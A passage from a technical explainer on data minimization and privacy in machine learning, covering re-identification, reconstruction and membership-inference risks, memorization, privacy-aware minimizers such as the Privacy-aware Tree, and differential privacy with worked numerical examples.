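With about a fifth of the digit data left, re-identification risk was still close to 1 for most of the methods, so the attacker nearly always ranked the right image first. A fifth of each 64-pixel image is about 13 pixels. Even if every pixel were either black or white, 13 of them could form 8,192 patterns, far more than the 450 images an attacker has to tell apart. The risk fell further on the bank data, but over some ranges deleting more data did not lower it.

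Reconstruction risk also remained substantial in both datasets at the heaviest reductions. After the evolutionary search deleted half the pixels, an attacker could use statistics from the public data to fill in much of the missing image.

But part of the remaining reconstruction score isn't leakage, because an attacker with no data about a person still scores above zero. Ganesh and colleagues would have made a stronger case by subtracting that baseline. The re-identification result doesn't have this problem because its baseline is close to zero.

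### Redundant values and distinctive ones

The attacker in these experiments predicts a deleted value from the values that remain. Suppose a hospital deletes waist sizes but keeps weights, and the two have a correlation of 0.9, as before. For a patient whose weight is two standard deviations above average, the attacker guesses a waist size 1.8 standard deviations above average and is typically off by about 0.44 standard deviations. Without the weight, the typical error would be one standard deviation.

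Redundancy between columns explains much of the mismatch between data volume and risk. A minimizer that considers only accuracy will delete a column that repeats another one, because the model doesn't need both. This does little to protect people, since an attacker can infer the deleted values from the remaining column. Deleting a column that nothing else predicts protects people much better, but it makes the model less accurate if the column also helps predict the label.

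Re-identification depends on distinctive values. In their slides on the study, Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a medical table that records a genetic marker for cancer. Someone deletes the names, which no model needs, but one row still shows a woman's age, 27, her sex and her postcode. An attacker looks up those three details in a public list of voters, finds the name Alice, and learns that Alice has the marker.

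Feature selection did little to stop an attacker from finding people's records in any of the datasets, while random subsampling lowered the risk roughly in proportion to the share of records deleted. For example, suppose a bank has ten columns of data on 1,000 customers and wants to delete 80% of it. If it deletes 800 customers at random, an attacker can find only the other 200, and the average risk falls to about 0.2. If it deletes eight columns but keeps exact account balances, nearly every customer still has a unique record, and the average risk stays near 1. Feature selection chooses columns by their correlation with the label, regardless of whether they identify people.

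Random subsampling scores well here because the score is averaged over everyone originally in the data, including the people removed, but the 200 customers who stay are as easy to find as before. Subsampling also loses more accuracy than the optimization algorithms for the same amount of deleted data, so the fact that its risk closely tracks the volume of data does not make it the best choice. Choosing a method requires comparing the options at equal accuracy.

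The best method can also depend on which risk matters more. On the bank data, re-identification risk fell more in step with dataset size under the approximation algorithm than under the other two, but reconstruction risk was higher under it on both datasets. The digits were harder to protect against re-identification than the bank records but seemed easier to protect against reconstruction, which Ganesh and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the pixels. More varied values do make people easier to single out and their data harder to guess. But the reconstruction score also falls as records get longer, whatever the attacker knows about each value, so part of the difference in reconstruction risk may come from the formula.

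### Adding a privacy score

Ganesh and colleagues then tried a simple repair. After a minimizer has made its choice, they give every entry a new score:

C = B + β·V

B is 1 if the minimizer kept the entry and 0 if it deleted it. V is a privacy score from 0 to 1 for the entry's column, with higher values for columns that are safer to keep. β is the weight given to privacy. The entries with the lowest C are deleted until the dataset reaches its target size.

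Columns with fewer distinct values get a higher V against re-identification, so sex is safer to keep than a phone number. V against reconstruction is higher for columns with a lower average correlation with the others, because they are less useful to an attacker trying to fill in missing values.

For a fixed number of deletions, the formula replaces a kept entry with a deleted one only if the deleted entry's V is higher by more than 1/β. A weight β below 1 therefore changes nothing. At β = 1.5, the gap must exceed 0.67, so only entries from the riskiest columns are replaced. At β = 3, a gap of just over 0.33 is enough, so privacy changes the minimizer's selection far more often.

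| β | Result on the digits, at equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | The original tradeoff |
| 1.5 | Re-identification risk less than half as high, reconstruction risk somewhat lower |
| 3 | Worse than at 1.5, but still better than at 0 |

The smaller gain against reconstruction may reflect a weakness in the score. Deleting a highly correlated column removes a clue to the other columns, but the attacker can easily restore it from the columns it was correlated with. The two versions of V can also contradict each other. For example, a patient number is unique to each patient and unrelated to any other attribute, so one version marks it for deletion and the other marks it as safe.

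The repair also helped on the bank data, but not on census records used to predict employment. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that a more thorough search for β would have helped on the census records, but they did not try one. The experiment shows that a designer can sometimes lower risk without losing accuracy just by making lower risk an explicit goal. There was room to lower it because the five runs produced many different datasets.

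### What the trained model gives away

The attacks discussed so far assume that the attacker has stolen the reduced data. An appendix to the study tests membership inference by attackers who have only the trained model. Some of the minimizers lowered this risk as they deleted more data, but again not in proportion to the amount deleted.

The researchers also tried differentially private training during the search. On the digits, this lowered membership risk at the same accuracy, most for the algorithm that models the utility. However, they trained the final model in the ordinary way, so it has no formal privacy guarantee.

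These averages can fall even when risk rises for the people whose records remain, because the test counts everyone in the original dataset as a member, including people whose records the minimizer deleted. Suppose an attack on the full-data model scores 0.70, where 0.50 is guessing. The hospital then deletes 80% of the records at random, and the attack's score on the remaining patients rises to 0.90. The new model wasn't trained on the deleted records, so the attack scores 0.50 on those patients. The average across all the original patients therefore falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

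Smaller datasets do tend to expose the people in them more. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied image classifiers that start from a large existing network and learn a new task from a smaller dataset. They measured the attacker's advantage as the true positive rate minus a fixed, low false positive rate. In a simplified model with m records per class, they proved that

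advantage ≈ constant / √m

The simplified classifier compares a new record with the average of each class. In a class of m records, one person's record moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/m, while chance variation among the other records moves it by an amount proportional to 1/√m. The attacker has to detect the first movement against the second, and their ratio is proportional to 1/√m. Cutting a class from 10,000 records to 100 would therefore make the attacker's advantage about ten times as large.

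In experiments on many image datasets, the attacker's advantage also fell as a power law as the datasets grew. It fell more slowly for the single most exposed person, and Tobaben and colleagues estimate that only an extremely large dataset would protect such people adequately.

### Fewer records, more repetition

Developers often fix the amount of training in advance, so halving the dataset doubles the number of times the model trains on each record. Staab and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that this repetition raises the risk of memorization, in which a model stores training examples closely enough to reproduce them. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the link between repetition and the amount of training text that people can extract is the most widely corroborated finding in research on memorization in language models.

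Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect with the number of training updates fixed at 51,200. They trained a language model, Olmo3-7B, on worked answers to mathematics, programming and other questions. To measure memorization, they had the model predict each word (or piece of a word) in a sample of training answers from the preceding text, and calculated the share it predicted correctly. Test accuracy is the average score on three sets of hard mathematics and science questions.

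| Passes through the data | Training examples | Training text predicted correctly | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% |

Accuracy more than doubled as memorization became complete, so a developer who chose a model by accuracy alone would pick one that had memorized its examples. The examples were not personal records, and predicting the next word from the correct preceding text is easier than extracting a whole record. Still, the result shows that a smaller dataset is strongly linked to memorization when the budget is fixed.

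In this experiment, memorization depended much more on the number of passes than on the number of examples. After 16 passes, it was nearly complete with both 200 and 3,200 examples. A hospital that halves its dataset could therefore also halve the number of training steps, so that each record is repeated no more often than before, although the model might be less accurate.

Keeping repetition constant may not be enough to prevent copying in every kind of model. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces. The generators needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good images, whatever the size of the dataset. They began to copy training photographs after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which is 3 million steps for 10,000 photographs but only 300,000 for 1,000. A developer with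 less data therefore has fewer steps in which to stop training after the images become good and before copying begins. Models with smaller datasets still copied sooner when every step used the whole dataset. At any given step, these models had all seen each of their photographs equally often, so repetition cannot be the whole cause.

Other people's data can also hide a person's own. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting biographies and other texts in the training data of language models, in up to 256 copies each. For the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) memorized the planted texts less than one trained on 100 billion. The paper recommends diluting sensitive text by enlarging the training data, which is the opposite of data minimization. Dilution lowers the risk from the finished model, but if the added text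 also contains personal data, a theft of the training data would expose more people.

Models also memorize some training examples more than others. In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 9,723 medical questions and answers, then prompted it with the first 100 characters of each. After ten passes through the data, the longest passage it reproduced exactly was already more than ten words long, and a small number of examples accounted for most of the risk. A hospital that checks a random sample of its records could easily miss those examples.

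### What a thief gets

Defenders of data minimization can reply that nobody can steal deleted data. If the hospital had deleted the genetic marker along with the names, and no other column predicted it, an attacker who matched Alice's row would learn nothing about her cancer risk. Random subsampling likewise gives everyone whose record is deleted complete protection from a later theft.

The re-identification experiment doesn't refute this reply. Its attacker already had every person's complete original record, so a successful match could reveal nothing new except the label and the fact that the person was in the dataset. A risk near 1 means that people were easy to recognize, but it is little evidence of how much the theft exposed. A thief who steals a fifth of the entries still gets fewer facts than one who steals them all.

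The reply is weaker against reconstruction, because a thief can recover part of what the hospital deleted. It also assumes that the hospital has deleted the data everywhere. All six methods in the study start with full records, so they don't protect against an attacker who breaks in before the reduction. Staab and colleagues point out that selecting a subset of records protects stored data only if the organization replaces the original database with the subset.

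The way an organization selects records can reveal whose records it chose. *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that runs a known selection rule on many overlapping groups of records and counts how often the rule picks each one. For image classifiers trained on a selected 20% of the data, the attack scored 0.84 at identifying the selected records, compared with 0.70 for a standard membership attack. The attacker needs both the selection rule and copies of the candidate records.

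The same paper reports that the attack can also distinguish candidates, whether selected or rejected, from people who were never considered. It scored 0.82 when the selection kept 40% of the candidates. That would matter to someone who was turned down for a trial of an HIV treatment. This result is hard to explain, because the formula for the attack's score does not use the trained model's output, and the selection rule alone should treat candidates and outsiders alike if they come from the same population.

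Before a hospital deletes the original data, it can check how far the reply holds for that data. It can fill in the blanks in Z as an attacker would, compare the results with the true values, and count the values it recovers more accurately than it could from population averages alone. Deleting the originals would only partly protect those values.

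## How do algorithms look for a better tradeoff?

The privacy score that Ganesh and colleagues tried changed a minimizer's choices only after it had made them. Other minimizers take privacy into account from the start. Most of them look for the rule g with the lowest total of two terms:

total = task loss + λ · privacy term

The task loss is the classifier's average loss on reduced records. The privacy term is larger when Z reveals more, and the weight λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to lower that term. The designer runs the algorithm with many values of λ, measures the accuracy and privacy of each resulting rule, and keeps the rules on the Pareto frontier.

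A weighted total can miss part of the frontier. Suppose a hospital has three possible forms.

| Form | Classifier's error | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10% | 80% |
| Medium | 14% | 70% |
| Coarse | 20% | 40% |

All three are on the frontier, because a lower error always comes with a more successful attacker. But the medium form has a lower total than the detailed one only if λ is above 0.4, and a lower total than the coarse one only if λ is below 0.2. No value of λ selects it. A designer who looks for the lowest risk with an error of at most 15% would find it. (If patients need not all get the same form, giving 60% of them the detailed form and 40% the coarse one is better still. The average error is again 14%, and the attacker succeeds 64% of the time.)

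### Training against a simulated attacker

The privacy term can be the success of an attacker, as in an early version by Hamm (2017), in *Minimax Filter*. With λ on the attacker's side, the problem is

minimize over g: (loss of the best classifier on Z) − λ · (loss of the best attacker on Z)

The minus sign is there because an attacker with a high loss learns little. Finding the best attacker for every candidate g would take far too long, so the algorithm trains the minimizer, the classifier and the attacker together:

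1. Hold g fixed and train the attacker to infer S from Z.
2. Hold the attacker fixed, and adjust g and the classifier so that the task loss falls and the attacker's loss rises.
3. Return to step 1.

Hamm tested the filters on recognizing facial expressions, emotions in speech and physical activities, while an attacker tried to identify the person. The filters reduced the attacker's success to near chance with little loss of accuracy. Hamm trained them on public data, so new users could filter their own records without handing over the originals.

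Hamm chose prediction losses because mutual information is hard to estimate for images and other records with many continuous values. The two approaches are closely related, however. Zhao and colleagues showed that if the classifier and attacker can be any function at all, and a standard loss called cross-entropy scores them, the problem becomes

minimize over g: H(Y|Z) − λ · H(S|Z)

Apart from a constant, this equals λ · I(S;Z) − I(Y;Z). Adversarial training can therefore approach the version of the privacy funnel in which only information about the label counts as useful, without calculating mutual information.

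Zhao and colleagues also proved that an attacker with no outside information about S must be wrong at least H/(2 log₂(6/H)) of the time, where H is H(S|Z), the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing Z. The bound is loose. If half of the patients smoke and Z reveals nothing about who does, H is one bit and the attacker is wrong 50% of the time, but the bound is only 19%.

### When the simulated attacker is too weak

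A minimizer can raise the attacker's loss without hiding any information. Suppose Z has two codes, "a" for a group with 90% smokers and "b" for a group with 10%. An attacker that has learned that "a" means smoker is right 90% of the time. If the minimizer swaps the codes, the same attacker is right only 10% of the time, but a newly trained one is right 90% again. Step 1 lets the attacker adapt to such changes, though it may not adapt fully before training ends.

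In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They trained six published methods on motion-sensor data to recognize a person's activity while hiding gender and identity. Then they ran records through each trained minimizer and trained a new attacker on the output. This attack requires no knowledge of how the minimizer works. The table shows four of the methods, with a score that rises with the attacker's accuracy.

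| Method | Gender, attacker used in training | Gender, new attacker | Identity, attacker used in training | Identity, new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| PPDAR | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.9% | 49.8% |
| MaSS | 1.3% | 65.1% | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| BDQ | 18.2% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 30.8% |

BDQ trains its minimizer to make the attacker uncertain instead of wrong, so swapping codes would not help the minimizer. But BDQ also failed against the new attacker. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found the same problem in models that estimate age. The simulated attacker's guesses became less accurate during training, but a classifier trained afterwards could still recover the attributes.

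Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the simulated attacker. Their method replaces each record with one drawn at random from a fixed set of real records. A neural network sets the probabilities so that people with different values of S often receive the same replacement, while the replacement still matches the original on useful attributes. One drawback is that the released records are real, so the people in the fixed set are fully exposed.

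Training against a stronger attacker cannot remove the conflict that arises when a useful attribute correlates with a private one. In *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025), which used celebrity photographs, accuracy fell most for attributes that correlated with the private ones and was preserved for less closely related attributes, such as gestures.

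### Penalizing information

Staab and colleagues built two minimizers from neural networks for their 2023 paper. In both, each attribute has a small network that sorts the attribute's values into at most five groups. During training, each value belongs to every group with some probability, which lets the algorithm improve the grouping in small steps. After training, the algorithm assigns each value to its most probable group. The first minimizer, AdvTrain, uses a simulated attacker that tries to recover all the personal attributes. The second, MutualInf, has no attacker and uses the mutual information I(X;Z) as the privacy term.

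Like the method in *Variational Leakage*, MutualInf works without a list of sensitive attributes, but it penalizes a bit of information about a patient's ethnicity no more than a bit about the weather on the day of the visit.

MutualInf also relies on a rough estimate, because it can't compute I(X;Z) exactly for long records. It minimizes an upper bound instead, and the bound becomes less accurate as the groups become more definite. Suppose X is yes or no with equal probability. If Z matches X 90% of the time, I(X;Z) is 0.53 bits and the bound is 1.27 bits. At 99%, I(X;Z) is 0.92 bits and the bound is 3.25 bits, although X contains only one bit.

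*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same form to a chain of language models that pass text to one another. It adds a penalty for the information that each model's output carries about a sensitive variable, with a separate weight for each model. It trains another neural network to estimate a lower bound on this information, so a poorly trained estimator makes leakage look small, as a weak attacker does.

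### The Privacy-aware Tree

Staab and colleagues' main proposal, the Privacy-aware Tree (PAT), is a decision tree trained without an attacker or an estimate of mutual information. It starts with all the sample records in one group and repeatedly splits a group in two with a question about one attribute, such as whether age is at most 50. The final groups are the leaves. The greedy merging algorithm for the privacy funnel works in the opposite direction, starting with every value separate.

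An ordinary decision tree picks splits that make the labels in each group as uniform as possible. The usual measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different values:

Gini(a) = Σ p_v (1 − p_v)

Here p_v is the share of the group with value v of attribute a. PAT adds a term for the set P of personal attributes:

score = (1 − α) · 2 · Gini(Y) + α · (1 − average of σ_p · Gini(p) over all p in P)

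A lower score is better. The factors 2 and σ_p = V/(V − 1), where V is the number of values attribute p can take, scale everything to between 0 and 1 when the label is yes or no. The first part improves the score when members of a group share a label, and the second improves it when they differ in their personal attributes. The weight α ranges from 0, where only the task counts, to 1, where only privacy counts.

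Suppose the hospital predicts a disease, and the only personal attribute is smoking. In leaf A, 90% of the patients are healthy and half smoke. In leaf B, 95% are healthy and 90% smoke.

| | Leaf A | Leaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Task part, 2 · Gini(Y) | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Privacy part, 1 − 2 · Gini(smoking) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Score at α = 0 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Score at α = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.415 |

Leaf B predicts the disease better, so it wins at α = 0. But anyone who knows a patient is in leaf B can guess that the patient smokes and be right 90% of the time, so leaf A wins at α = 0.5. The two scores are equal when 0.36(1 − α) = 0.19(1 − α) + 0.64α, which gives α ≈ 0.21.

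PAT can also split an attribute such as occupation into two groups of several categories each, whereas most trees can separate only one category from the rest at each split. It finds these groups by sorting the categories in several ways and trying every cut through each sorted list.

### Turning the tree into a form

PAT still has to turn the tree into a form that patients can fill in. Suppose the tree first splits patients at age 50, then splits the younger ones by whether they smoke and the older ones by whether they weigh more than 80 kilograms. The second question depends on the answer to the first. Staab and colleagues want people to be able to answer each question independently, with the same options for everyone, so PAT collects all the cuts the tree made on each attribute and turns them into answer options. In this example, the form asks every patient for one of two age ranges, smoking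 status and one of two weight ranges.

The form preserves all of the tree's accuracy, because the answers always determine the leaf. But it can reveal more than the leaf does, because three two-option questions allow eight combinations of answers and the tree had only four leaves. PAT scored the privacy of the leaves, while an attacker sees the combinations. For example, the leaf of young non-smokers may have equal numbers of men and women, but the form also records their weight range, and most of the heavier ones are likely to be men. The designer therefore has to run attacks on the finished form rather than rely on the score used to build the tree.

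### PAT against six other minimizers

Staab and colleagues compared PAT with AdvTrain, MutualInf and four simpler methods.

| Minimizer | How it reduces the data |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Divides every attribute into the same number of groups, ignoring the task |
| Feature selection | Keeps the attributes that best predict the label, in full detail |
| Apt | Imitates a classifier with a decision tree, guided by a score for lost detail |
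| Iterative | Starts with a few groups per attribute and reduces their number while accuracy stays above a limit |

Three of the datasets come from a 2014 census survey of California and were used to predict employment (372,553 people), income (183,941) and public health insurance (152,676). The others cover hospital patients, loans, and crime rates in American communities. The crime records describe places, so they are a weak test of protecting individuals. The researchers built each reduction on 60% of the data, chose the frontier on another 10% and reported results on the remaining 30%. They trained new attackers for these tests, which avoids the mistake that Chen and colleagues exposed.

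PAT generally had the best frontier on every dataset, and each run took one to three seconds. Apt needed more than 24 hours at this scale, so the researchers limited its depth and stopped each run after two hours.

That limit makes the comparison with Apt less informative. PAT also had more chances to find a good tradeoff, with 108 combinations of α and tree size, while each neural minimizer had nine values of λ and at most five groups per attribute. However, the larger attack network mentioned earlier recovered much more than the standard attacker from one of AdvTrain's reductions and no more from PAT's, so tests with the standard attacker may have overstated AdvTrain's privacy.

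In further tests, reductions designed on 2014 employment data worked about as well on data from 2015 to 2018. Protecting all the personal attributes together hid a single attribute, such as sex or marital status, nearly as well as protecting that attribute alone.

### A shorter employment form

In one example, PAT minimized a form used to predict whether someone has a job, with α = 0.7 and at most 20 leaves. The form's 16 attributes originally had 196 possible values in total, and PAT reduced these to 34. Ten attributes, including race and ancestry, shrank to a single option, so nobody would need to ask about them. Ages from 20 to 63 became one range, and 24 education categories became about five levels.

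The classifier's error rose by 0.01, or one more mistake per hundred people. The attacker's average error on personal attributes was 0 with the full records, which contain every answer, and rose to 0.23 with the reduced ones. In this census example, introduced earlier, guessing the most common values gives an error of 0.275. The attacker therefore does only 4.5 percentage points better than guessing with the reduced records, compared with 27.5 with the full ones.

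This average covers 14 attributes, so the attacker could still beat guessing by 21 points on three of them and learn nothing about the rest. Sex was well protected, with an error of 0.48. The score appears to leave out age, because the researchers counted only categorical attributes as personal.

The form collects more detail than a tree with 20 leaves suggests. Its six remaining questions have 24 answer options in total, which allow at least 448 different combinations. Some combinations will be rare, and the average error does not measure the risk to the people who give them.

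### Attackers who know more

Staab and colleagues also attacked PAT's reductions of the income data using side information. When the reduced data was still detailed, side information made little difference, because the attacker could already recover most values. When the data was coarser, the attacker who knew the exact value of every attribute but one did best. Even then, coarsening the last attribute made it noticeably harder to recover, so a reduction can still help someone whose other data has leaked.

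Repeated breaches weaken the protection. In one test, the attacker's error was 0.47 with one PAT reduction and 0.48 with another. An attacker who had both reductions for the same people had an error of 0.45. The combined attack also beat both single attacks in the other three tests. It mostly averaged the predictions of two separately trained attackers, so a more sophisticated attack might do better.

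In the linking test, the attacker tried to match a list of occupations to a list of birthplaces. The table shows the attacker's success as a multiple of the success of guessing without the breached records.

| Reduction | Groups across all attributes | Success compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| PAT, 8 leaves, α = 0.3 | 21 | 1.0 |
| PAT, 20 leaves, α = 0.3 | 43 | 1.3 |
| PAT, 50 leaves, α = 0.3 | 348 | 1.9 |
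| PAT, 50 leaves, α = 0.9 | 200 | 1.1 |
| Uniform | 30 | 1.5 |
| AdvTrain, no weight on privacy | 33 | 1.4 |

More detail helped the attacker when α stayed the same. But the PAT form with 200 groups and a high α revealed less than the uniform form with 30 groups, so which values were grouped together mattered more than the number of groups.

### What PAT cannot do

PAT needs a sample of full records to design a form. On the employment data, using 5% of the training records gave almost the same results as using all of them, but that is still about 11,000 people. Staab and colleagues suggest outside audits and guaranteed deletion for this sample, which are easier to arrange for a short project than for a running service.

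PAT also isn't guaranteed to find the best reduction, because it picks one split at a time. It can miss attributes that predict the label only together, such as the two matching yes-or-no attributes described earlier, because splitting on either one alone does not improve the prediction. If that attribute is personal, the split also worsens the privacy part of the score. PAT doesn't guarantee a minimum error for attackers either, as the paper's reviewers noted.

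Finally, PAT works only on tables. It has no way to coarsen a photograph or a paragraph.

### Text, video and guarantees

Work since then has mostly extended minimization to other kinds of data. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* searches for the least revealing version of a chatbot message that still gets a good answer. Software marks the personal details in the message, and each can stay, become vaguer or disappear. The algorithm works in two stages:

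1. Change each detail on its own. If both removing it and making it vaguer spoil the answer, keep it as it is.
2. Start with the most heavily censored version of the rest. If the answer fails, restore one detail by one step, always trying the most private untested version next. Stop at the first version that works.

Eight details with three options each allow 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, so the order of the search matters. A language model picks the more private of two versions. Its picks matched human judgments 71% of the time, and 89% on pairs where people largely agreed with one another.

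GPT-5 could still answer open-ended messages adequately with 85.7% of the personal details removed, compared with 19.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. So which details are necessary depends on the model as well as the task. The search is more useful for measuring oversharing than for preventing it, because it compares each answer with the chatbot's answer to the full message. When the researchers asked language models to choose the changes without a search, the models tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them.

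*Minim* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that browse the web. Software on the user's side filters each page before the agent sees it, based on scores for how necessary and how sensitive each element is. By the paper's own measure, this cut leakage to 10.1% of what the full page would reveal and gave a better tradeoff than methods that used only one of the two scores.

In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) try combinations of ordinary edits to surveillance video, such as skipping frames, blurring, masking and removing the background, rather than training a minimizer. For each combination, they train a new attacker to infer attributes such as gender and skin tone, and they keep the combinations on the frontier. This is slower than PAT's scoring of splits, but it measures the risk of what the system would release.

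*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2025) presents a method for organizations that have already trained a model. A second network is trained to edit classifiers so that they use fewer attributes and still give nearly the same answers. This network can then edit a new classifier for the same kind of task in one step, without retraining. Its training objective has the familiar weighted form, but the second term only counts attributes, so a lower count does not necessarily mean a lower privacy risk.

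*Decoy* (Segalini, Soi and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing guarantee, but for a different problem. A company wants an outside provider to train a model without learning the values the model predicts, such as a building's electricity use. The method reshapes these values so that their distribution looks the same in every direction, then applies a secret rotation. The provider trains the model to predict the encoded values, and the company decodes the predictions. Segalini and colleagues proved a lower bound on the provider's error in reconstructing the original values, which holds even if the provider knows how those values are distributed.

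The proof assumes an ideal encoding, which real data only approximate. In tests on four datasets, attackers who knew only the range of the values did no better against the strongest versions of Decoy than if they had guessed the midpoint. Accuracy ranged from higher than with the original values to moderately lower. The method hides labels but leaves the input records readable, so it could not replace a shorter form for patients.

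## Does differential privacy call for more data or less?

Most minimizers have no privacy guarantee, so an attacker stronger than the one tested may still succeed. Differential privacy limits what a published result or model can reveal about one person, whatever the attacker does. Reaching a given accuracy under that limit usually takes more people's data, which conflicts with horizontal minimization. However, using fewer attributes of each person can help.

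### What epsilon means for one person

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who can see how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. If the count rises on the day someone takes time off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess why. Adding random noise to each count prevents this, because a rise of one could then easily come from the noise.

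An algorithm A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in a million, and the simplest methods set it to zero. (The earlier comparison with least privilege used powers of 2 instead of e, which only changes the scale of ε.)

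Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Clara's record is in a hospital's dataset. If δ is zero, seeing the output can raise that chance to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.995% when ε is 10.

The guarantee covers only the effect of Clara's own record. If the output shows that smokers tend to fall ill, someone who knows that she smokes can infer her risk whether or not she took part. The guarantee also covers only the output, so a thief who copies the hospital's files still learns everything in them. Minimization limits what the thief would find, but deleting records or columns does not guarantee any particular ε.

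### A private average

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the average of a measurement that runs from 0 to 1. One patient can change the sum by at most 1. To hide a change of that size, the hospital can add Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero and has a standard deviation of 1.41/ε. Dividing the sum by the number of patients, n, leaves noise in the average with a standard deviation of

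1.41 / (n · ε)

If the patients are a random sample of a larger population, the average also has a sampling error of at most 0.5/√n. The table compares the two at ε = 0.1.

| Patients | Privacy noise | Largest sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.005 |

The noise exceeds the largest sampling error when there are fewer than 8/ε² patients, or 800 in this case. With many more patients, privacy reduces accuracy only slightly.

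If a hospital with 10,000 patients deletes all but 100 records, its sampling error grows tenfold but its privacy noise grows a hundredfold. The hospital could bring the noise back down to 0.0014 by raising ε from 0.1 to 10, but the guarantee would be almost worthless. The deletion protects 9,900 people if the files are stolen, but it makes the published average either less accurate or more revealing about the 100 people who remain.

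Vertical minimization has the opposite effect. If the hospital publishes k such averages and wants the same overall ε, it can add k times as much noise to each. Steinke shows that this method needs that much noise when δ is zero, although a small positive δ allows the noise to grow more slowly with k. A hospital that drops nine of ten measurements can therefore publish the remaining one with a tenth of the noise.

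### Training with noisy gradients

A model is harder to protect than an average because training uses the records many times. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a general version:

1. Pick a random batch of records.
2. For each record, calculate the gradient, a list showing how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would change the loss on that record.
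3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a fixed limit, such as 1, shrink it to that limit.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise to every entry in the average.
6. Use the result to adjust the parameters, then return to step 1.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the model at each step, and the noise hides a change of that size. Software then calculates ε for the whole training run from the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of records and the number of steps. Larger batches help because the same noise is spread over more records, as it is when an average includes more patients.

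Removing irrelevant attributes can make this kind of training more accurate. Suppose a simple classifier has one parameter per column, each column holds +1 or −1, and only 10 of the 1,000 columns help predict the disease. A record's gradient is then equally large in every column, so clipping it to a length of 1 leaves about 0.03 per column. If the hospital keeps only the ten useful columns, clipping leaves about 0.32 in each. The noise on each parameter stays the same, so the useful part of the gradient becomes ten times larger relative to the noise.

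The hospital can use medical knowledge or public data to choose the columns without revealing anything about its patients. If it instead picks the columns that best predict the disease in its own records, the choice depends on those records, and the hospital has to count it towards the total ε.

### Central and local noise

Both examples use central noise, so the hospital still collects the true values. With local noise, each patient's device adds the noise before sending any data.

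Local noise makes the average much less accurate than central noise does. If each patient adds Laplace noise to a value between 0 and 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1.41/(ε√n). At ε = 0.1, this is 0.141 with 10,000 patients, and central noise achieves the same level with 100. A hospital that uses local noise to learn less about each patient therefore needs far more patients for the same accuracy.

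The method suits companies with a very large number of users. In *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018) note that Apple's iOS and Google's Chrome both used differential privacy when collecting data, with privacy settings that users could not change. They add that a user who wanted a stronger guarantee could submit only a random sample of the data.

### How a secret sample strengthens the guarantee

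That advice relies on a result called privacy amplification by sampling, which seems to favour using less data. Suppose the hospital runs a differentially private algorithm on a secret random sample, and each patient has probability q of being in it. The guarantee then improves from ε to

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With a 10% sample, an ε of 1 becomes about 0.16. The formula follows from averaging two cases. With probability 1 − q, Clara is not in the sample, so her record has no effect on the output. With probability q, she is, and her record can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε. The average multiplier is therefore at most (1 − q) + q·e^ε, and ε′ is the logarithm of this bound.

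Amplification does not make a smaller dataset better for the private average. If the hospital samples 1,000 of its 10,000 patients and uses ε = 1, the noise is 0.0014 and the amplified guarantee is 0.16. If it uses all 10,000 patients with the same noise, the guarantee is 0.1, which is stronger, and the largest sampling error falls from 0.016 to 0.005. Fay, Mair and Sjölund (2023), in *Personalized Privacy Amplification via Importance Sampling*, conclude that the main purpose of sampling is to save computation, not to improve the tradeoff between privacy and utility. Amplification also has less effect on weak guarantees. The same 10% sample reduces an ε of 10 only to 7.7.

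The gain disappears for anyone the attacker knows is in the sample, for example because the attacker has stolen the sampled records. DP-SGD benefits from amplification at every step, since each batch is a new random sample. But the hospital must keep everyone's records throughout training to draw those batches.

### Why a useful sample does not earn the same gain

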